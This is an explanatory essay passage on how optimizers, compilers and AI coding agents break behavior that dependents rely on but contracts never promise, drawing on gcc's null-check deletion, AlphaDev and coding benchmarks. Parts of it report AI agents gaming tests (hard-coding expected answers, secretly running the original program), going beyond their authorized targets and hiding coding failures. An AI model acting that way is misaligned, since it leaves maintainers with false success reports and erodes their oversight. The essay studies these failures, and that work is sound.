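| Freeze what users notice | Whose work a change disrupted, usually from complaints | Users who never complain, and the cost to everyone else |
| Use version numbers and deadlines | How to reach dependents, how long they need, and which changes matter to them | Changes the maintainers didn't expect to matter |

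## What does an optimizer do with whatever the contract leaves open?

All of these remedies start with a person who suspects that a change could hurt somebody. An *optimizer*, such as a compiler, a learning algorithm or an AI agent, searches for the option that scores best on a stated objective. Unless that objective includes the dependents' needs, those needs don't affect which option the optimizer picks.

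### A contract-bounded optimizer

As before, let *S* be the set of behaviors that the contract allows and *W* the set under which a dependent works. Write *I* ∈ *S* when an implementation *I* has a behavior in *S*, and let *c*(*I*) be its cost, such as its running time. A *contract-bounded optimizer* solves

minimize *c*(*I*) over all *I* ∈ *S*.

An optimizer treats every option the contract allows as equally acceptable except for differences in performance. Its problem doesn't include *W*, so it will choose an implementation that breaks a thousand dependents over one that breaks none if the first runs a microsecond faster.

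Suppose the maintainers of `members(group)` now spread each group's records over several servers. The code collects the records and sorts them by joining date, which keeps the founder first as before. An engineer tells an optimizer to make the call faster without violating the documentation, and it compares three implementations (the timings are invented):

| Implementation | Time | Keeps the contract? | Whom the billing script charges |
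|---|---|---|---|
| Collect all records, then sort by joining date | 12 ms | Yes | The founder |
| Collect all records, don't sort | 9 ms | Yes | Whoever comes first on the first server |
| Return only the first server's records | 4 ms | No, members are missing | Not considered |

The optimizer rejects the third option and picks the second, which saves three milliseconds by skipping the sort. The call still returns every member "in any order", as documented, but the billing script relied on the sort and now charges the wrong person.

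The maintainers could prevent this by promising the order, which would remove the unsorted version from *S*. But they would first have to know that somebody needed the order, and they would give up the kind of freedom that let Google adopt a faster `std::sort`.

They could also change the objective to *c*(*I*) + *h*(*I*), where *h* is the expected harm to dependents, measured in the same units. Saving three milliseconds would then rarely justify a wrong bill. However, *h* is hard to estimate for dependents that nobody knows about.

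### Why search disturbs more than an ordinary edit

A programmer who edits existing code leaves most of it alone, so most unpromised behavior survives without anyone trying to keep it. An optimizer that builds a new implementation from scratch doesn't preserve that behavior by default.

Suppose a program has 20 behaviors that its contract doesn't promise, and there is a 1% chance for each that someone depends on it. A small edit that changes one of them has a 1% chance of breaking somebody's work. If a new implementation had a 50% chance of matching each old behavior by luck, it would change about ten of them, and the chance of breaking something would rise to about 10%.

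Assuming that unpromised behavior survives by luck is also too optimistic, because it often takes work to maintain. Sorting a list, copying it before handing it over, and checking for an error that should never happen all take time. If each of the 20 behaviors slows the program a little, the fastest implementation has none of them, and the chance of breakage is 18%.

This argument is weaker for an optimizer that makes small changes to existing code and keeps the ones that help. It also applies to people, since an engineer who rewrites a function for speed will drop the same sorting step. But she may ask a colleague why it was there, and she will try only a handful of versions, while an automated search can try millions.

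### Compilers and undefined behavior

Compilers have worked this way for decades. The C standard leaves the effect of some operations completely open, such as reading memory through a null pointer (one that points to nothing) or adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, and calls this *undefined behavior*. In *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, Popescu and Lopes (2025) trace it to the language's early goal of running fast on every processor. Processors handled cases such as overflow differently, and making the results uniform, or detecting every error, would have required extra instructions.

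Compiler developers later found another use for this freedom. Under the resulting rule, given in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013), a compiler may replace a piece of code if, for every input, either the program's result stays the same or the original program triggers undefined behavior. *S* therefore contains every program that matches the source code on inputs that don't trigger undefined behavior, and the compiler looks for a fast or small one.

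In 2009 this freedom turned a minor mistake in the Linux kernel into a serious security hole. The mistake was in the TUN driver, which lets ordinary programs act as network devices:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads data from the address stored in `tun`. The next two return an error if `tun` is null. The programmer should have put the check before the read.

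By itself, the mistake was fairly harmless. A null pointer refers to address zero, which the kernel normally makes inaccessible, so the read would stop the process. If an attacker found a way to place data at address zero, the read would succeed, but the check would still detect the null pointer and return an error.

The compiler, gcc, deleted the check. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behavior, so gcc could assume that `tun` was non-null from the first line onward, which made the check redundant. Without the check, an attacker who controlled the data at address zero could reach code that used that data to write to memory, and take control of the machine.

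The published attack worked, but few machines were exposed to it. The Register (2009) reported that the bug affected kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1, which only a test version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 had adopted. The attack also needed either the security extension SELinux or the audio program PulseAudio.

Kernel developers corrected the order of the lines and began compiling the kernel with `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, which makes gcc keep null pointer checks. Sabin (2009) asked in a discussion of the attack, *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, why gcc had no warning for checks it treated as useless.

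Twelve years later, Wunner (2021), in *net*, applied the same reasoning to the option itself. He was trying to speed up the kernel's network code and noticed that the option left in checks he thought unnecessary. He argued that a null pointer would already have stopped the process before it reached the check, and he considered proposing to drop the option to see whether any security specialists objected. Another developer, Dan Carpenter, told him about the TUN attack, in which address zero had been readable. Wunner agreed that the checks had a purpose and said he would record it in the description of his change. The original description had said that keeping the checks made broken code harder to abuse, but hadn't explained how.

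### How common is code that a compiler may delete?

Wang and colleagues call code *unstable* if a compiler can remove or change it only by assuming that undefined behavior never happens. Their tool, Stack, imitates an aggressive compiler and optimizes each function twice, first without that assumption and then with it. It reports any code that is removed only the second time. In the TUN driver, `return POLLERR` runs only if `tun` is null, and a null `tun` causes undefined behavior. Under the assumption, the line can never run, so Stack reports it.

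Between July 2012 and March 2013, the researchers ran Stack on widely used programs and found 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed, including 32 in the Linux kernel. In one of the programs, plan9port, gcc's optimization made a number-printing function print minus signs forever when given the most negative integer. The researchers also checked the Debian Linux distribution and found unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 packages written in C or C++, or 40%. One redundant check is enough to count a package, so this isn't the share with dangerous bugs. Stack also misses some unstable code, including three of ten known examples from real systems.

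The researchers also tested 12 compilers on six typical safety checks. Compilers commonly deleted these checks, and did so more as they improved. The 2001 version of gcc removed one of the six, the 2006 version two, the 2007 version three and the 2013 version five. The newer versions removed more because they could infer more from the standard. Turning optimization down did not reliably protect the checks, since some compilers removed them even at their lowest setting.

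The database program Postgres contains working code that could later break in this way. Stack produced 68 reports for it, 26 of them about checks that none of the tested compilers removed. Wang and colleagues call these "time bombs". Like the billing script, they work with the current implementations but can fail under another that the contract allows.

### The case for letting compilers do this

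Compiler developers reply that the standard permits these deletions and that programmers should fix the broken code. They also argue that many legitimate optimizations, including the removal of unnecessary checks, use the same reasoning, and that a compiler cannot reliably tell which checks the programmer needs.

Popescu and Lopes give the example of a loop on a 64-bit computer that counts with a 32-bit integer and uses the count to find items in memory, which requires a conversion on every pass. If the compiler may assume that the counter never overflows, it can use a 64-bit counter instead and skip the conversions. This makes the loop up to 40% faster on some processors.

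They then measured how much this freedom speeds up whole programs. They modified LLVM so that they could turn off 18 separate uses of undefined behavior, and ran 129 performance tests on 24 programs totaling 7.3 million lines of code. Overall, using undefined behavior made little difference to speed. Where turning off these uses slowed a program, small improvements to the optimizer or optimizing the whole program together could often recover the lost speed. These results cover one compiler and the kinds of undefined behavior it uses, so they don't rule out large losses in particular programs. But they make performance a much weaker general defense of deleting safety checks.

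The usual compromise is a compiler option that narrows *S*. Besides the one for null pointers, gcc has `-fwrapv`, which makes integers that grow too large wrap around to negative values, and `-fno-strict-overflow`, which does this for addresses as well. Wang and colleagues note that such options can slow programs, cover only some kinds of undefined behavior, and may mean something else or nothing in another compiler. The standard also allows a compiler to keep the programmer's overflow check and carry it out quickly, using a signal that many processors already produce when a sum is too large.

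Compiler developers don't always use all the freedom they have. According to Popescu and Lopes, LLVM's C compiler doesn't exploit some undefined behavior unless programmers request the optimization, because a common coding pattern triggers that behavior and exploiting it would break many programs. The developers are estimating *h*, at least roughly, and a compiler that follows their decision is no longer purely contract-bounded.

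### AlphaDev makes sorting faster

AlphaDev, an AI system from Google DeepMind, searched for faster ways to sort very short lists. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) describes the search as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction to a program. After each move, the system ran the unfinished program on test lists and compared the output with the correctly sorted lists. The reward combined correctness with speed, which the researchers measured either directly or by counting instructions.

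AlphaDev sorted three elements with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human program. It matched the human record of 28 for four elements and cut the count for five from 46 to 42. For five elements, the researchers gave LLVM's C++ library, libc++, a 43-instruction version instead because it translated into more efficient C++. The library's sort became up to 70% faster for lists of five elements and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000, which it sorts by repeatedly sorting short pieces.

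AlphaDev saved one of the instructions with a shortcut that Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, say "looks like a mistake". One step in the human program finds the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's version compares only A and B, which is safe because an earlier instruction has already ensured that B is no larger than C. The step would fail if a programmer copied it somewhere without that guarantee.

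AlphaDev might have disturbed programs by changing the order of tied elements, as Google's new `std::sort` did. Whether it could depends on which lists use the new routines. LLVM's public code review, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022), identifies those lists.

DeepMind's Marco Gelmi first proposed the routines for whole numbers only. Reviewers asked whether other types could benefit, and he added floating-point numbers. They also suggested using the routines for other small values, but in a test with optional integers (which may hold a number or nothing), the routines made sorting four elements about 14% slower on one kind of processor. A programmer can also supply her own rule for comparing elements. The new routines apply that rule more often than the old ones, so a slow rule would cancel the benefit. The reviewers therefore agreed to use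 the new routines only with simple built-in comparisons.

In LLVM's source code, the routines apply only to numbers that each take up no more space than a memory address, are stored side by side, and are sorted by a standard comparison such as "less than". Two equal integers are identical, so no program can tell which came first. A program also can't count how often the sort compares elements, because it doesn't supply the comparison code. The contract therefore allows only one possible sorted list, and only the speed of the sort can differ.

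Floating-point numbers are a small exception. They have a positive and a negative zero, which compare as equal, but dividing 1 by them gives opposite infinities. Gelmi's code swaps two elements unless the first is strictly smaller, so it can reverse a pair of zeros. This could change a program's behavior, though I doubt it would affect many programs.

The restrictions made the change much safer for dependents, but that wasn't why the reviewers chose them. They discussed speed at length and never raised the order of equal elements. If the timings had been slightly different, they might have extended the routines to records with several fields, where that order is visible.

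AlphaDev's tests for three elements covered every possible ordering, so a program could not pass by handling only some of them. Tests for larger tasks can rarely cover every case. The researchers also had AlphaDev speed up a routine that reads numbers in a compact format, and they judged its correctness on 80 sample inputs. When tests replace the contract, the optimizer's real *S* is every program that passes them, which may include programs that break the contract's promises. AI agents sometimes exploit their tests by producing such programs.

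### A circuit that relied on its chip

An optimizer can also come to depend on behavior the contract leaves open. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He worked with a chip with components, called cells, that a computer can rewire. His program generated many random designs, loaded each onto the real chip, scored its performance, and combined and altered the best to produce the next generation.

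After thousands of generations, it produced a circuit that did the job in an area of just 100 cells. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes that the circuit had no parts outside the chip and no clock, which a conventional design would use to measure the length of each wave. Some cells had no wired path to the output and seemed useless, yet the circuit worked worse when they were disabled. They affected the rest of the circuit through physical properties of the chip that no data sheet guaranteed.

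Here the chip corresponds to `members(group)`, its data sheet to the contract, and the evolved circuit to the billing script. Thompson's program tested each design on one part of one chip, so it measured only whether the design worked with *i*, the behavior that this piece of silicon happened to have. A design that used a stray electrical effect could score as well as or better than one that used only documented features. The test didn't penalize designs for using the effect, and the circuit worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

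A human engineer would probably never have found this design, because she would have worked from the data sheet. Working that way protects her from accidental dependence, but it also keeps her from using anything the data sheet omits. Testing every design on several chips would have favored circuits that work on all of them, much as randomizing a hash table's order discourages programmers from relying on one order. When AlphaDev's researchers optimized for measured speed, they timed programs on 100 machines, which made it harder for a program to score well because of one machine's quirks.

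### When an objective leaves something out

In each of these cases, the optimizer's objective omitted something people cared about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI objectives with business contracts, which economists expect to be incomplete because covering every situation is costly or impossible. It recommends that AI researchers plan for objectives that will always differ somewhat from what people want.

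In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission does serious harm. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and wants more of each. All the features draw on limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only *J* of the features (*J* < *L*), and the machine keeps improving its score.

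Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. The limit is that the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The objective mentions only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with high diversity and well-being, and that nothing can fall below zero. It might then go through these stages:

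| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine's score rises throughout, while total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Someone who watched only the initial rise would conclude that the objective was good.

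Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective ends at its minimum. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem identifies when the outcome becomes as bad as one likes. Pick any level of total value, however low. Optimizing any incomplete objective eventually takes the world below that level, provided that two conditions hold:

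- The states that are both possible and at least that good form a bounded set (strictly, a compact one). Pushing the world far enough in any direction then leads to something either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

The proof starts from the state that gives the machine its highest score among all states at least as good as the chosen level. From there, the machine could raise its score further by giving up a little of an omitted feature. Its best scores therefore all lie in states below the chosen level, and it eventually reaches them regardless of how it searches.

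A simpler example shows how quickly value can fall. Let *x* be a feature in the objective and *y* an omitted one, with *x* + *y* at most 0, so each unit gained in *x* takes a unit from *y*. Let the harm to people be 2^(−*x*) + 2^(−*y*). The harm is 2 when both are 0, about 32 when *x* is 5 and *y* is −5, and about 1,024 when *x* is 10 and *y* is −10. Each further unit of *x* reduces harm by half as much as the last, while the resulting loss of *y* adds twice as much harm as before. If *y* can't fall below −5, the harm can't rise above about 32.

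### Which conditions does software meet?

Software meets the theorem's starting assumption. An instruction to reduce latency leaves out almost everything that dependents care about, and a contract adds only the behavior somebody thought to promise.

Program optimization only partly meets the assumption that features compete for resources. Sorting members by joining date and checking a pointer both take time, so an optimizer gains by dropping them. But much unpromised behavior takes no time to keep. An optimizer may still switch between two equally fast orders by chance, but it gains nothing by doing so. And when AlphaDev's routines sort integers, the objective covers almost everything that a program could detect.

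The theorem requires that an omitted feature can fall low enough to make the outcome arbitrarily bad, and software usually doesn't meet that condition. The machine in the theorem can sacrifice anything outside its objective, but an optimizer bound by a contract must still satisfy all of it. It can make `members(group)` faster, for example, but the call must still return all the members. The harm therefore can't exceed what the worst behavior in *S* does to the dependents, and once their programs have broken, further changes often do little more harm. The worst case can still be severe, as in the TUN driver, where the worst permitted behavior let an attacker take over a computer.

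For most software, then, the result about final states is more useful. It predicts that a thorough optimizer will remove every unpromised behavior that slows the program down, as happened with the sort by joining date and the null-pointer check. It doesn't predict how much harm follows, because that depends on who was relying on the removed behaviors.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective, whereas maintainers can intervene, as Cloudflare did when it reversed its DNS change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that intervention can solve the problem in their model. The person tells the machine to improve the features she currently cares about most, lets it make a small change, and reconsiders. Each step is an improvement if the machine wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than she can react. If it might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain, the only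 safe choice is to switch it off at once. Holding every omitted feature constant also removes the problem in the model, but this is hard when nobody can list those features. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the theorem with other work that suggests limiting how hard a machine optimizes.

To intervene, the person also has to see what has changed. In the model, she observes the whole state of the world before choosing the next objective, but the maintainers of `members(group)` see only that the call has become three milliseconds faster.

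## How do AI coding agents treat behavior that no test covers?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands until it reports that the task is done. It usually works from a short written request and can run the project's tests to check its work. The request rarely describes much of the program's behavior, so in practice the tests define what else the program must do.

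Suppose the maintainers of `members(group)` ask an agent to make the call faster. Their only test checks that the call returns all three members of a small group, in any order. The agent removes the sort by joining date, the test passes, and the billing script charges the wrong person. A version that returned only the first hundred members would also pass, although it would break a documented promise. If the test had compared the result with a saved list, the agent would have had to keep the order to pass, even though nobody had promised it.

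Real tests can miss bugs and reject correct code. For a bug-finding benchmark, Pawel Huryn put 105 bugs into two working programs, and their test suites still passed. Most were bugs that the programs' developers had once fixed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the second problem in coding benchmarks that reuse tests from past changes to open-source projects. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular solution, so the tests can reject other correct ones.

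### Agents rewrite curl

curl is a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices use it. In 2026, agents produced at least two replacements for it in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. One, called urlx, appeared first. The other followed in November and kept the name curl, and the people behind it say it cost $8,600. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, counted 185,000 lines of C that the agents had turned into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks.

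Stenberg, who has maintained curl since the 1990s, was fascinated but not very impressed. AI models had trained on curl's code for years, and the agents also had thorough documentation, thousands of tests, and hundreds of open-source programs that show how people use the library. They only had to convert the code and polish it until the tests passed. He thinks copying curl as it stood at one moment is doable because the project has made "a perfect specification" of itself.

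Hyrum's law suggests that "perfect" is too strong. The tests cover behavior that curl's contributors thought to check. A rewrite could pass them all and still change some timing, wording or odd output that one of curl's many users relies on. Running the hundreds of public programs with the new library would be a stricter check, but would still miss private programs and scripts.

Stenberg himself objects that curl keeps changing. During those three weeks its developers merged more than 300 changes, including a little over 200 bug fixes, and the rewrites have none of those fixes. The people behind the rewrites could translate each new change, at about 11 a day. But the fixes come from a community of users, contributors and maintainers, which the agents didn't copy. He says that only curl has proved it can keep its interfaces stable for decades, and that it will take decades to learn whether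 an alternative can do the same.

Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language such as Rust would have prevented 14 (17.3%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl project had confirmed so far in 2026. One reader replied that this was a very good reason for a rewrite. The other 67 came from different kinds of mistakes. An agent that translates the code faithfully will reproduce them, but if it corrects them, it may break the work of people who relied on them.

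AI can also find faults that curl's users have missed. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities that an Anthropic scanning service reported to the project in November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five and classified 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports identified real problems. Three others weren't bugs, and one had the problem backward, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg notes that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, whereas users complain when curl does something they didn't expect. An agent can't learn which behavior people count on just by reading the code, though it can find possible faults that way.

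The developer of urlx had already tried this approach on libxml2, a library for reading XML files. According to a post on HN Showcase, the developer pointed the agent Claude Code at libxml2's tests and got a Rust replacement. The post also mentions Anthropic's attempt to have agents write a C compiler. A C compiler suits this method better than most programs because C has a detailed standard and an existing compiler can supply the right answer for most test programs. Even so, a new compiler could follow the standard and still make the Linux kernel less safe, because the kernel needs null-pointer checks that the standard lets a compiler delete.

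Agents have made large rewrites much easier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Rewrites change more unpromised behavior than small edits do, so more rewrites will probably cause more behavioral breaks unless people also check for breaks more carefully.

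### Maintainers judge changes that pass the tests

Agents also make smaller changes to existing programs. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects and counts an issue as solved if the agent's change passes the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know whether maintainers would accept the changes that pass.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. Most of the AI changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know which changes were human-written, and they approved only 68% of those. To allow for inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%.

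After this adjustment, the approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been accepted. The maintainers rejected changes mainly for not properly resolving the issue, breaking other code in the project, or being poorly written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the maintainers also found more of them that passed without working properly.

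Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and it thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe the agents of 2025. An earlier METR study of 18 tasks similarly found that agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was unusable without changes because of weak tests, poor formatting or low quality.

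A maintainer's approval is a stricter standard than passing the tests, but it still shows little about whether a change breaks software outside the project. A maintainer may notice that a change damages another part of her own project, but she is hardly more likely than the agent to know about a billing script at another firm that depends on the old behavior.

### FrontierCode and unstated requirements

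In June 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). An updated version grades, among other things, regression safety, which means that the change doesn't break what already worked (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task, and wrote criteria for grading the agent's work. An agent that fails a blocking criterion gets zero for the task. Otherwise its score is a weighted total, so a score of 49% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49% of the agent's changes.

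Cognition argues that most benchmarks test how well models follow detailed instructions, which models already do very well. FrontierCode's requests are less detailed. Its "thoroughness" criteria cover requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent will fix both.

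The table shows selected scores. Those for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from Anthropic's November comparison, reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The others are Cognition's October figures.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
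| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Opus 5.5 lost about nine points on the harder version, while Kimi K3 lost more than 26. Some models may be much better than others at inferring requirements that a request omits. However, the new tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files on average, so missing requirements can't fully explain the drops.

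More computing doesn't always raise a model's score. According to Franzen, Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum effort setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the setting just below it.

Maintainers can only grade requirements they have thought of, and they miss some. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition's checks often found subtle edge cases in the original solutions. In one check, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own code. FrontierCode measures how well agents respect a fuller contract than the one a test suite covers, but it leaves out behavior that no maintainer knows anyone uses.

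### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also pass tests in a way that defeats their purpose, for example by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. If the task is to rebuild an old program, the simplest trick is to have the new program secretly run the old one, so that the output always matches. ProgramBench is a benchmark of such tasks, and its instructions, quoted in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), forbid both this trick and downloading the original source code.

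How often agents misbehave depends heavily on the model and the test. An OpenAI evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The evaluation measures overstepping rather than cheating on tests, but an agent can use either to report success on a task it can't complete honestly.

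Progress may not be steady. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline omits the comparison. Without a starting rate, "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. Even a low rate matters when maintainers rely on an agent's own report to decide whether to release a change or keep looking for problems.

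### Running the old program beside the new one

When an old program still works, an agent can run it and the new version on the same input and compare the outputs. For example, if the two versions of `members(group)` return the same people in different orders, the comparison reveals the change even if nobody documented the order or wrote a test for it. The agent can therefore use the old program as a much more detailed substitute for the contract.

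*ProgramBench* (2026), from Meta, gives an agent a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The agent has to write a new program with identical behavior. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to SQLite and the video program FFmpeg. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks, the documentation isn't the complete contract, so agents have to learn the rest by experiment. In Meta's study, four leading agents spent between 23% and 34% of their actions probing the original program.

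*GitSwarm* (2026) has many agents work on the same ProgramBench task and instructs them to observe the program's output, error messages, exit behavior and timing. This covers most of what another program could detect. ProgramBench grades the result with hidden tests that another agent wrote with access to the original source code. Some of these tests may involve obscure cases that are hard to discover by running the program, much as users may rely on details that the new program's author never noticed.

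Agents have become fairly good at this kind of work. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a similar benchmark, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR. The new program must match the original's output exactly, including on tests the agent hasn't seen. The 25 programs include tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. Claude Opus 4.7 led the initial results with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, although every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026) reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251, and METR and Epoch estimate that a person would have needed 2 to 17 weeks.

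These results are strong evidence that agents can recover a lot of unpromised behavior without a written contract, but they come from programs that suit the method. ProgramBench tests only deterministic behavior, which is the same on every run, and excludes programs that have to communicate with websites. Cloudflare's DNS resolver would be harder to compare, because two correct servers with different stored records can give different answers to the same question.

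A comparison also reveals only differences that the chosen inputs trigger, so it can easily miss rare cases, just as the small first stage of a gradual release can. If two versions differ on one input in 10,000, it takes about 46,000 randomly chosen inputs to have a 99% chance of seeing the difference. Carefully chosen inputs can reveal it in far fewer comparisons, but somebody has to guess which inputs will expose it. Git's two compression methods, for example, differed only on the longer of two test files.

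Deciding which differences matter is harder. Cognition describes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent must write a replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The code must determine whether two networks have the same structure and how their points correspond, and on one kind of network it must run at least 5,000 times as fast as NetworkX. The hidden tests compare the replacement directly with NetworkX, but they check only that a correspondence is valid. Two networks often have several valid correspondences, and a program may rely on the one NetworkX returns first.

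If the tests required the same choice every time, they would protect that program but might rule out the fastest methods. The agent faces the same dilemma with `members(group)`. It can see that the old version put founders first, but not whether anybody needs that order. Keeping the order would mean giving up the three milliseconds that the maintainers asked to save.

### Asking what dependents need

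An agent can look in the code of dependent programs to see whether they rely on a behavior, even where no Beyoncé Rule has led developers to put their tests in one place. It can read unfamiliar code, work out how to build it, run the tests with the old and new versions of a library, and investigate any failure.

This could change what maintainers find practical. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task at its "high" setting. If checking one dependent cost the same, checking all 6,317 dependents of gson 2.3.1 would cost roughly $42,000. If an automatic search showed that only 5% of them used the changed part, checking those would cost about $2,100. A company planning a major upgrade would not find that expensive, though a volunteer might.

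An agent that reads the billing script could notice that the script charges the first person returned, even if no test checks who is charged. Reading dependent code this way might catch some of the many behavioral breaks that its tests miss. It can't help when the agent isn't allowed to see the code, or when a person opens a spreadsheet and charges whoever is in row one.

### Information, instructions or ability?

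An agent that breaks the billing script may have failed for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| What the agent lacked | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The script was in another firm's private code | A test from that firm, or a gradual release |
| Instructions | The agent could have found the script, but the request mentioned only speed | A request to check who relies on the current behavior |
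| Ability | The agent read the script and didn't realize that it relied on the order | A better model, or a human reviewer |

Researchers could separate these causes by giving an agent the same task three times, first with only the request and the tests, then with an added instruction to protect dependents, and finally with the billing script as well. If the instruction alone prevented the failure, the agent already had the information and ability it needed. If the agent still failed after seeing the script, the cause would be a lack of ability.

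The mix of causes differs between the existing benchmarks. MirrorCode's instructions are to match the old program, which agents can run, so most failures there probably reflect limited ability or too small a budget. METR suspects that better prompts and feedback would fix many of the failures in its study. FrontierCode is designed so that its requests omit requirements agents can infer, so it tests whether they can work without full instructions.

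Better models should fail less often for lack of ability, and the rise from about 30% to 56% on MirrorCode suggests that they already do. They may also need fewer instructions. But they still won't know about a private script that depends on behavior they change. Benchmarks can hardly measure that problem, because a fair task has to be solvable with the information provided. ProgramBench argues that its tasks are fair because an agent could observe every behavior they test. An agent could therefore score 100% and still break someone's work that it had no way of knowing about.

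## Can an optimizer be told to leave everything else as it was?

The maintainers of `members(group)` could try to protect the billing script by asking the optimizer to make the call faster and change nothing else. No optimizer can obey that literally, because users can detect any gain in speed, and the only implementation that changes nothing is the existing one.

The maintainers could allow the optimizer to change only the speed. Suppose it finds that each server can keep its records in joining order, so the code only has to merge them. The call takes 11 milliseconds instead of 12 and the founder still comes first, but the servers use more memory, which is also observable. A customer who runs the software on a small, cheap machine may not have memory to spare, even if the maintainers do.

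The instruction therefore needs a ranking of which changes matter. The optimizer could minimize

*c*(*I*) + Σ *w*(*b*) × Δ(*b*, *I*),

where the sum covers every observable behavior *b*, Δ(*b*, *I*) is how much the implementation *I* changes that behavior, and *w*(*b*) is how much the change matters. The billing firm would give the order of names a large weight and three milliseconds almost none. A company that makes the call a million times an hour might do the opposite. Nothing in the code determines these weights, so the maintainers still have to find out what their users need.

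Even so, programmers often tell each other to change nothing else, and it works because the listener takes this to mean avoiding any other change that somebody would mind. Researchers have looked for a way to give machines a substitute for that understanding.

### From the frame problem to side effects

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the *frame problem*. They wanted a program to reason in logic about the results of its actions. A programmer can easily state that moving a box changes its position. But logic alone doesn't imply that the walls keep their color, so the programmer has to state that too, and do the same for every other pair of action and fact. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, this could take 100,000 statements, nearly all about things that stay the same.

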